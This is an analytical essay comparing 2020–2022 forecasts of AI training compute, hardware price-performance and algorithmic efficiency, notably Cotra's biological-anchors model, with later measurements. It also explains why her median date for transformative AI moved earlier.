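In 2022 Cotra's projection looked too high. She had thought it quite likely that a training run costing at least $20 million would finish by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million, and Lohn and Musser estimated that training even a trillion-parameter model would cost only $19 million. Cotra's projection included models that companies kept private, so it could still have been right, but there was no public sign of runs that size. In her August 2022 update, she wrote that a fall in technology shares had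 made a billion-dollar run by 2025 seem a little less likely.

Three years later, her projection was much closer than the superforecasters'. Grok 4 cost about half of what she had projected and 14 times what they had. The comparison is slightly unfair to the superforecasters because their figure of $35 million was for 2024. With costs growing 3.5-fold a year, that would become about $120 million in 2025, still a quarter of Grok 4's cost. But in 2024 itself, OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs, including the one for GPT-4.5. In 2025, developers were already spending more on a single run than the superforecasters' figures implied for 2050.

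The superforecasters had ample information, since they made their forecasts more than two years after Cotra. They treated a few flat years as normal and adjusted from there. Cotra asked how much the richest companies could spend if they came to believe that scaling worked. The tournament's experts came about an order of magnitude closer to her figures than the superforecasters did.

Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling trend would break. If the trend had continued to July 2025, the largest training run would have used about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 900 times Grok 4's total. The trend had probably broken before they wrote, because GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute it predicted for that release date.

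But Lohn and Musser expected the slowdown to matter more than it did. Growth in training compute fell from 11.5 times a year to about five, which was still fast enough for larger runs to remain a main source of progress. They also reported that some experts doubted developers could split training across many more chips than they already had. The largest system they described had 4,480 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Lohn and Musser described a $2 billion run on 83,000 GPUs as within a nation-state's budget. By 2025 OpenAI alone was spending several times that each year on compute for research and development.

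### GPT-5 and the pause after GPT-4.5

Training compute did not rise with every new model. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how developers divided their compute. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Post-training then makes the model useful, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attempts at a task. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

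Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute effectively in post-training. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a model needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pre-training to the same performance. Post-training was such a small part of the total that developers could multiply it many times before it affected the budget.

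Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, since each experiment takes longer on a larger model and good post-training tasks are slow to collect. Anthropic's models were meanwhile beating OpenAI's at programming. GPT-4.5 had also disappointed many people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. Another hundredfold increase in pre-training compute would have brought GPT-5 to about 10²⁷ FLOP.

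For a time, then, the largest training runs did not produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its compute, while the compute of the largest runs kept growing fivefold each year. xAI's Grok 4 was probably a larger run than GPT-4.5, but the estimated gap in cost is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. On this evidence, no run had clearly passed GPT-4.5 by early 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, although the same list gave an outdated record for data centres and may have missed newer models.

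Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that growth in training compute would resume with GPT-6. Developers were raising post-training compute as much as tenfold every four months, so it would soon take up most of the budget, after which further growth would require larger runs. The prediction was right about the direction, since OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was its largest training run ever, which places it above GPT-4.5.

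How far above is unknown, but a rough estimate is possible using Denain and Wu's assumptions, which the next part of this section describes. One Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If 100,000 of them ran at 35% of that speed for 90 days, they would complete about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Astra was trained on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If those were two and a half times as fast, the total would be about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4 used. Fivefold annual growth since Grok 4 would have brought the total to about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Astra could have reached that with a longer run, more chips or less precise arithmetic, but OpenAI has published too little to tell whether it did. Nvidia's chief executive has spoken of plans for 400,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's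 latest*.

### Errors that cancelled

Cotra's forecast of training compute was more accurate than her forecasts of spending or FLOP per dollar. In her model, spending $1 billion in 2025 at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which at a cost of $500 million is 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Compared with Grok 4, Cotra's spending figure was too high by a factor of 2 and her FLOP per dollar too low by a factor of 2.5, so her compute figure was only 20% too low. Her dollar figures are in 2020 dollars, so adjusting for inflation makes the spending and FLOP-per-dollar errors slightly larger.

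| | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 inputs, for 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| The same with her 2022 correction | $1 billion | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Superforecasters, for 2024 | $35 million | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, 2025 (estimate) | $500 million | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The correction in the second row dates from August 2022, when Cotra concluded that her 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. She had based it on an Nvidia chip from 2017, and the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful. Large companies also paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's rated speed instead of a third. Taking 2.5 for each of the first two factors and 1.5 for the third gives a total of 9.4 times. With this correction and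 the same $1 billion, her projection for 2025 would have been nearly eight times Grok 4's compute.

Whether the correction was right depends on what FLOP per dollar means. Hadshar reported that by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of hardware price-performance had passed both the superforecasters' figure for 2024 and Cotra's corrected one for 2025. Actual training runs seem to get far fewer FLOP per dollar. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars for two Chinese developers. They assume that a chip with the H100's rated speed rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour and that pre-training uses 15% to 35% of that speed. These assumptions imply between 2 × 10¹⁷ and 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with Cotra's original 4 × 10¹⁷ in the middle. The corrected figure may describe the FLOP per dollar a chip could deliver over its life at its purchase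 price, but the original is closer to what developers got.

The errors cancelled partly by luck, but the way developers plan may also have contributed. OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each generation up to GPT-4. A developer that plans this way chooses an amount of compute first and then pays whatever it costs. If compute is cheaper than a forecaster expected, the developer also spends less than expected, and the forecaster's errors on price and spending offset each other.

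Cotra's projected growth rate was also accurate. At her prices, a run of AlphaStar's size cost about $1 million in 2020, so her path to 2025 implies that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, almost the same as the fivefold growth Epoch AI measured. After 2025, her projected growth slows to 1.9-fold a year, because she assumes that spending doubles every two years and compute prices halve every two and a half. Her model puts the largest run at about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and 1.4 × 10²⁷ in 2027. If fivefold growth continues, her model will soon be far too low.

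Astral Codex Ten gives a lower rate for recent growth in compute, 3.6 times a year, because its figures also draw on projections for the next few years. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer training runs. Cotra's spending projection already accounts for run length, because she projected the cost of the compute in one run, and a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs twice as much. Astral Codex Ten says she left length out, which is true only if "spending" means the cost of chips and data centres.

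### The price of hardware

Since 2023, the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved faster than any of the three projections assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year, a doubling every 1.7 years. Cotra assumed the equivalent of 32% a year and the superforecasters 18%. Lohn and Musser's central assumption was 19% a year, a doubling every four years, and their most optimistic was 41%, a doubling every two years.

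Three years is a short time to judge a forecast that runs to 2050 or 2100. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Anyone measuring the rate of improvement just before that change would have concluded that the superforecasters were too optimistic.

Some of the disagreement comes from how a FLOP is defined. Standard arithmetic uses 32 bits for each number, and by that measure the 2020 A100 offered only 5% more FLOP per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Lohn and Musser concluded that prices had stalled. But neural networks tolerate less precise numbers, and chip designers had used this to make training two to three times faster. Cotra allowed for further gains of this kind and for chips that handle data movement more efficiently. The tournament asked only about the price of general processing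 speed, so the superforecasters had no reason to include these gains.

### What the cost of one run leaves out

Before the final training run, developers try out ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that final runs accounted for 9.6% of it. Final runs accounted for 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

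These shares are uncertain. The estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final run's share of FLOP is probably higher than its share of dollars. Even so, three companies of very different sizes spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs.

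Cotra assumed that a whole project would cost two to ten times as much as its final training run, so a $1 billion run implies a project of $2–10 billion. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025, which falls within that range. The comparison is loose because a company's annual budget covers several models, but her forecast looks better against total spending than against the cost of the largest run.

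It also affects how to score her model, which is about what a developer could afford. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, $9 billion buys 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 18 times as much as Grok 4 used. Training compute growing fivefold a year would take about 1.8 years to increase that much. No developer would spend its whole research budget on one run, because it needs experiments to make a large run likely to succeed. But the largest run on record is still a low estimate of what a developer could afford.

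Reinforcement learning makes the cost of a run harder to compare across years. The model has to produce many attempts at each task, and chips do this at a lower fraction of their rated speed. Denain and Wu therefore assume a much lower utilisation for this stage than for pre-training. A dollar buys fewer FLOP in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, so two runs with equal FLOP may differ considerably in cost. It is also unclear where one run ends. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's compute could reasonably include the larger model's. Lohn and Musser excluded the compute for preparing data, an omission that mattered less for the models of 2020.

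A training run does not include inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so inference was not yet the largest use. Inference runs on the same chips as training, though, and developers can move chips between the two from month to month.

Capital spending is larger still because a company has to build a whole data centre before it can use part of the centre for a few months. Epoch AI estimates that the centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon operates for Anthropic, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At that price, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s costs $5 billion. If the owner spreads that cost over four years, a three-month training run on them accounts for about $310 million, or one-sixteenth of the investment.

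Lohn and Musser's argument about chip supply still applies to these totals, but over a longer period. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of the world's AI compute doubles annually. Epoch AI estimates that the chips in use at the end of 2025 were equivalent to roughly 12 million H100s, on one assumption about how quickly buyers install them. At 30% of their rated speed, these could perform about 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, and training Grok 4 took less than half a percent of that. If both growth rates hold, a single run would need all of the world's AI compute about eight years from now.

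## Algorithmic efficiency: the assumptions of 2020 and later measurements

Cotra's errors on spending and hardware prices nearly cancelled out, so her forecast of training compute in 2025 was close. No other error offset her underestimate of progress in algorithmic efficiency. Training methods have improved much faster than she assumed, although researchers disagree widely about how fast.

Researchers can measure how much compute old and new methods need for the same performance by retraining the models, but this is affordable only for small ones. They can also estimate it by fitting a statistical model to developers' published results.

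### The AlexNet measurement

Cotra relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, in which two OpenAI researchers, Hernandez and Brown (2020), counted training computation directly. They used ImageNet, a test in which a program assigns photographs to categories. Their copy of AlexNet, the 2012 classifier, had the right category among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. They trained later models until each matched that score, then calculated the total training FLOP by multiplying the FLOP per image, the number of images in one pass through the training set, and the number of passes.

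EfficientNet-b0, a model from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the FLOP per pass. Together these give the 44-fold reduction in compute over seven years, or a halving every 16 months. At the original rate of Moore's law, hardware would have become only 11 times more efficient in that time.

Even a direct count depends on choices. AlexNet's training ran for 90 passes, but it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that shrank the newer models' adjustments during training, which often raised their measured efficiency by two to four times and hardly changed their final accuracy.

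Hernandez and Brown thought the factor of 44 was probably too low as a measure of progress in the field, because developers tune new models for their final score rather than for how quickly they pass an old one. The measurement also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet's performance possible. To illustrate how large such gains could be, they guessed that an early game-playing program, simply scaled up, could have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go as well.

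The rate differed on other tasks. The compute needed to match the 2015 model ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a harder target, halved every 17 months. For machine translation, the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. Efficiency improved even faster in Go and the video game Dota, but in each case the gains came from one research group over a year or less.

### Why Cotra assumed a slower rate

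Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes. Besides the 16-month figure, she had a result showing that in linear programming, a branch of optimisation, the time to solve a standard set of problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for 21 years. She also had Christiano's reading of a 2013 survey of six fields, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

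Cotra thought these rates would overstate progress towards a transformative model. They were measured on narrow problems with clear scores, which large groups of researchers could work to improve. Nobody has a transformative model to test, so the compute needed to train one would fall only as a side effect of progress on other things, such as image classifiers or language models. It might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. According to Hadshar, she therefore lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step and that some readers would prefer to shorten the time instead.

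Cotra's argument was reasonable, but Hernandez and Brown's paper also contained reasons to expect faster progress. They had argued that their figure underestimated progress, and their translation result concerned language, the field that produced the later surge. Their 16-month doubling time would have implied a 13-fold gain over five years, compared with fourfold at Cotra's rate.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, though they were more cautious about spending and hardware. The organisers asked them how much efficiency on ImageNet would improve over AlexNet by 2024 and 2030. The superforecasters' median answers imply that the compute required halves every 1.6 years, which is somewhat slower than the past trend but faster than any rate Cotra used. The two forecasts are hard to compare because Cotra's was about a general and poorly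 defined ability rather than a single image test.

### Statistical estimates for images and language

Two months after the tournament closed, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute image models need to reach a given accuracy halves about every nine months. Erdil and Besiroglu collected published ImageNet results, with the compute and data behind each, instead of retraining models. They then fitted an equation in which a model's accuracy depends on its effective compute and effective data. The fit estimates how much extra compute each year of better methods is worth.

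The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4 to 25 months, so it includes both Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and the fast end of Cotra's range.

Erdil and Besiroglu explained the difference from the 2020 study partly by its easy target. An old method can reach a low score with modest extra compute, so newer methods save little. A high score may be almost out of the old method's reach, and the savings then look enormous. In their data, the halving time is 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.7 months for 88%. (This is a stricter accuracy, counting only the first guess. AlexNet scores about 63%.)

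Astral Codex Ten gives this as the main reason for Cotra's error, because matching AlexNet's score was an easy task, the frontier of AI is a hard one, and measured progress differs between them by a factor of ten. The figures only partly support that explanation, since nearly all of the tenfold difference comes from the last step, where accuracy is close to the best that any model had reached. Between 60% and 84% accuracy, the halving time changes by less than a third. At roughly AlexNet's level, it is half the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured, so most of the disagreement between the two studies must come from their methods. One possible cause is better software for running chips, which Hernandez and Brown may have given to the old models as well as the new ones when they retrained them all.

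For language, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They began with a known scaling law, in which a model's prediction error falls as its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D grow:

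error = A / N^α + B / D^β

They then replaced N and D with effective values that grow at a constant rate each year, even when the actual values stay the same. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add. For example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every eight months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

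Their preferred version of the equation gave an efficiency doubling time of 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. They tried about 90 versions, and the ten that made the best predictions for models left out of the fit gave 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. People usually round these results to a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out later stages of training and techniques such as prompting a model to reason in steps. It also cannot separate better algorithms from better data, because both reduce the compute needed for a given score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains may come from data quality, which would make "algorithmic progress" a poor name for them. The article puts the annual gain at several-fold and possibly ten-fold or more, but notes that relaxing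 some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the rate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues never observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. They warned that their work gives no strong reason to think modern methods would let a tiny model match a very large one.

### Estimates that include newer models

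In late 2025 Anson Ho returned to the question with different co-authors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. This avoids the problem that models quickly reach the top of any one benchmark. The scale also captures improvements from post-training, since a model that reasons better scores higher.

They assumed that capability C depends on training compute F and on a term b for the quality of the methods:

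C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute alone. They estimated it within families of models that share a recipe but differ in size, so better methods cannot explain the differences in capability. The average k was 0.168, using natural logarithms. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. They took this factor as the annual gain in efficiency.

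The weak point is k, because only three model families had enough data to estimate it, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. The first two gave annual gains of fivefold and fourfold, and LLaMA 3.1 gave 20-fold. With the statistical error within each family included, the range is 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress, so the data barely rule that out. The authors doubted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no good reason to drop it. They also calculated the rate among the models that used the best methods for their date, even if they weren't the most capable, and got ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

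That December, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, published an even higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 times a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. The estimate comes from a line fitted to the models that used the least training compute for their level of ability. It measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls, and it includes post-training.

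Several things can make catch-up look faster than progress at the frontier. A later developer can train a small model on a large model's outputs, and the small model's FLOP count then omits the compute used to train the large one. Ho and colleagues removed such models from their data for this reason. Later developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, or their training data may contain some of the benchmark questions. Reasoning models also complicate the comparison because they replace some training compute with more compute per answer.

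Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 benchmark study, took part in an online exchange about catch-up rates. Both sides accepted that threefold was too low, and one suggested 10 to 32 times a year (one to one and a half orders of magnitude). They disagreed about how much confidence the data allowed.

### Gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates express progress as a single rate, which assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT, 2025) tested this assumption by training small language models and undoing recent improvements one at a time to measure how much extra compute each model then needed. Most changes saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch to the modern type of network, gave a 7.9-fold gain,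 compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Before then, most language models were LSTMs, which read text one piece at a time and keep a running memory. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. To reach an easy performance target, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times less. They extrapolated both trends to about 10²² FLOP, the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold advantage.

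Gundlach and colleagues identified one other gain that grew with scale. In 2020 developers had a published rule for dividing a larger compute budget between a bigger model and more data, but it favoured bigger models too much. A corrected rule followed in 2022, known as Chinchilla after the model DeepMind trained to test it. At 2023 scale, it cut the compute needed by another factor of 3.7. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two gains together account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total the researchers reconstructed for 2012 to 2023. That total averages 2.1-fold a year, which halves the compute needed every 11 months.

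Ho and colleagues had estimated only a 6.6-fold advantage for the transformer at about the same scale, one-fiftieth of what Gundlach and colleagues found. Their equation assumed that the transformer lowers error by the same proportion at every size, so it could not show an advantage that grows with scale. But the larger figure depends on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than 29 million parameters, and a small change in the slope of the LSTM's curve changes the result a great deal. They also suspected that the gap might be smaller if LSTMs were tuned more, which has rarely been done at large scale.

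Their reconstruction excludes gains from data and from anything invented after 2023, so it probably underestimates total progress. They also cite another researcher, Whitfill, who argues that the 22,000-fold total is about ten times too high, because compute and methods improved together and the statistical estimate for methods includes some of the gains from compute. Over nine years, dividing the total by ten lowers the annual gain only from threefold to about 2.4-fold.

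If a few large inventions account for most of the progress, a smooth trend is a less reliable guide to the future. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a review of the literature by a University of Chicago team, reached a similar view. It found that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow efficiency gains, and forecasters could no longer treat the two as separate inputs.

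The finding also means that measured progress depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers, all using the same design in which only part of the network processes each word. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold and does not grow. Cotra stated her requirement in terms of 2020 methods, and transformers were already standard by then, so their advantage over LSTMs should not count as progress since 2020.

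A rough tally of the main changes since 2020 avoids that problem. The corrected rule for dividing compute gives a 3.7-fold gain. Reasoning training was worth about 10 times as much pre-training compute, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Together, these two multiply to 37. Including the partial-network design at twofold and better data at up to threefold, both uncertain, brings the product to as much as 220 or so. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the combined gain is smaller than the product, and reasoning models cost more to run. Still, the 37-fold total is about nine times the fourfold gain that Cotra's rate gives for five years.

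### Five years of compounding

Differences in annual rates of improvement compound. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every two and a half years, efficiency improves fourfold in five years. If efficiency instead triples every year, it improves 243-fold over the same period, about 60 times as much, or 1.8 orders of magnitude.

The table applies each rate to a five-year period. No source claims that its rate held for exactly those years.

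| Source | What the rate describes | Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, central value | Training a transformative model | 2.5 years | 1.3× | 4× |
| Superforecasters in Hadshar | ImageNet, 2024–2030 | 1.6 years | 1.5× | 9× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet | 16 months | 1.7× | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language pre-training, compared with LSTMs | 11 months | 2.1× | 41× |
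| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image models | 9 months | 2.5× | 100× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language pre-training | about 8 months | 2.7–3× | 140–243× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models on many benchmarks | 4.6 months | 6× | 7,800× |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 2–3 months | 16–60× | 10⁶ to 8 × 10⁸× |

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. At Cotra's rate, matching it in 2025 would have taken 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, and at threefold a year, 1.2 × 10²¹. At the slower of MIRI's two rates, it would have taken 3 × 10¹⁷, less than AlexNet used in 2012. It is very unlikely that anyone could train a model as good as GPT-3 with so little compute. The catch-up rate may be right for 2023 to 2025, when developers were adopting several powerful new techniques at once, but it cannot simply be extended to earlier or later years.

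### How much of the error this input explains

According to Astral Codex Ten, correcting Cotra's estimate of algorithmic efficiency alone would have brought her forecast very close to current forecasts. The post says she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of 1.3. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of 3. Replacing 1.3 with 3 raises her total to 8.3-fold, which closes most of the gap between her forecast and actual growth.

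Almost all of Cotra's error in effective compute by 2025 came from her assumption about algorithmic efficiency. Her projection of training compute was nearly right, but her efficiency gain was too low by a factor of about 60 if the threefold rate is correct, or by a factor of ten at Gundlach and colleagues' slower rate.

The claim is weaker for later years. In Cotra's forecast, physical compute grows only 1.9-fold a year after 2025. With her rate of algorithmic progress, total growth is about 2.5-fold a year, less than the post's figure of 3.6. Correcting only the algorithmic rate raises the total to 5.6-fold, about half of the measured 10.7. A forecaster who made only this correction would have the right level for 2025 but would then expect progress to slow too much.

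Cotra's limit on the total gain from better methods would also need correcting. If that limit were a hundredfold, methods improving threefold a year would reach it in a little over four years, after which the faster rate would make no difference.

It is also unclear which measured rate belongs in her model. The model requires the rate at which compute falls for a level of ability that nobody has reached, in training runs far larger than any in these studies. Catch-up rates are probably too fast, because later developers can copy what worked. Rates for pre-training alone are probably too slow, because they leave out reasoning training. The sixfold estimate is the closest match because it covers frontier models and post-training, but it has one of the widest ranges.

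Cotra assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on general abilities to be slower than progress on narrow tests. The evidence so far does not support this, since estimated progress in language models, which are far more general than image classifiers, has been at least as fast. But developers can aim at language benchmarks too, so the comparison does not fully test her point about goals that nobody can measure. Epoch AI's later Direct Approach model makes the adjustment explicit by multiplying the rate for image models, about 2.5-fold a year, by a separate factor for how well progress in vision carries over to transformative AI.

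Algorithmic efficiency looked like a minor input within the range that Cotra's and the superforecasters' forecasts covered. The superforecasters expected efficiency to improve faster than Cotra did, but they also expected slower growth in spending and slower declines in hardware prices, which far outweighed the faster efficiency gains in her model. When Hadshar slowed the superforecasters' efficiency rate to allow for the difficulty of general tasks, as Cotra had done with hers, the results barely changed. Efficiency became the largest source of error because the measured rates for language models were well outside the range of both forecasts.

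## Why the median dates moved earlier

When Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 in August 2022, she did not correct her largest error, her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. Most of her reasons for the change concerned other matters, such as what AI would have to do to count as transformative. A reader asked beneath her post whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since newer data pointed to a doubling about every year.

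Her new forecast gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given it a 15% chance by 2036.

### The reasons Cotra gave in 2022

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was that she had lowered her bar for a transformative model. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost any job a remote worker does, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine-learning research and engineering. She gave an example in which human researchers would need ten more years to train an AI that can do science. With AI developers that make the field ten times faster, they would need only one year. Automating AI research would therefore change the world almost as soon as automating science would.

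This was a change in definition, but it assumes that a shortage of human labour holds AI research back. One reader disputed this, arguing that the best scores on two hard benchmarks had come from fairly simple techniques and a huge amount of compute, so AI researchers would still have to wait for chips. The objection has some weight, since most of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to experiments.

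Her second reason, that short effective horizons now looked more plausible, followed from the first. A model that only had to speed up AI research would not need the human-like efficiency at learning new skills that had led her to favour longer horizons in 2020. Programmers have also published an enormous amount of code, which contains most of the reasoning behind it, while biology papers leave out much of the thought behind an experiment.

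Cotra said she had seen little evidence that training models to be efficient learners took less compute than she had expected. When some people cited EfficientZero, a program that learned to play video games from a couple of hours of practice, she replied that it had needed those hours to learn facts such as that a paddle moves left and right, which a person would notice within a minute. So this reason for an earlier date also came from the new definition, and its effect could be large. In the worked example above, the medium-horizon median crosses in 2045 and the short-horizon one in 2035. A forecaster who moved all her weight from the first to the second would make her date ten years earlier, as large a change as Cotra's whole revision.

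Cotra also added an anchor for language models scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. A language model has an effective horizon of about one subjective second, while the old short-horizon anchor had a median of 32 seconds. Dividing that anchor's 10³¹ FLOP by 32 gives about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Cotra had considered this possibility in 2020 but gave it too little attention, so the change is closest to a corrected error. The new anchor may soon be tested, because at the growth rate that Astral Codex Ten reports, the largest runs of 2026 have already passed 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That figure is imprecise, since entering Cotra's central inputs directly into her formula gives about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. At the current rate of growth, developers would reach even the higher figure in about a year.

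The last item on her list, a nearly tenfold correction to FLOP per dollar, moves the crossing in the worked example from 2045 to 2042. Two of its three parts corrected mistakes in her 2020 estimate, which had used an outdated chip and public rental prices. The third, better use of each chip's rated speed, was partly an improvement made since then. The correction also seems to have been too large, because Grok 4's estimated cost implies only a 2.5-fold one, which moves the crossing to 2043.

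Cotra had extrapolated progress in hardware and algorithms as simple trend lines. She now thought progress should depend on how much companies invest in research, a point she credited to Shulman. If language models make money, companies will spend more on research than the trend implies, and AI systems may do some of the research themselves. This change filled a gap in the model that she had pointed out in 2020, but she had no new measurement to support it. Algorithms later improved faster than her trend, but Astral Codex Ten judges that AI's contribution to AI research had barely begun to matter by early 2026.

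Only two of the reasons were mainly new evidence. Deep learning kept improving with scale between 2020 and 2022, when it could have stopped, and this made Cotra modestly more confident. Progress on some benchmarks was also faster than forecasters had predicted. She was unsure how much this should count, because her method made no clear predictions about the near term. To make one, she would have had to know how well mice could write code after thousands of years of being bred for programming.

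Her likelihood ratio of three reflected both what she had observed and her further thinking about the question. The further thinking appears to have contributed much more to the ratio, and therefore to account for most of the revision.

### What pushed the other way

Cotra judged the reasons for later dates much weaker than those for earlier ones. One was the lack of commercial products built on language models, which suggested either that the models were less impressive than they looked or that companies found them hard to use. That reason stopped applying three months later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Another was the fall in technology shares, which made very expensive training runs a little less likely.

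The Chinchilla result on dividing compute between model size and data also pushed her dates later. In her formula, the number of training examples grows with P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. Chinchilla implied that the number should grow in proportion to P. If the two rules agree for a model the size of GPT-3, a model with 1,700 times as many parameters needs 1,700^0.2, or 4.4, times as many examples under Chinchilla's rule as under hers, and its training compute rises by the same factor.

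Some readers thought this was backwards, because developers could still train models by the old rule, so a better rule could only reduce the compute needed. Cotra held the number of parameters constant, at a figure taken from the brain, and a model of that size needs more data under the new rule. A forecaster who held performance constant instead would have found that the compute required had fallen, as Gundlach and colleagues did when they counted Chinchilla as a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency. Holding performance constant seems better, because nobody needs a model to have as many parameters as a brain.

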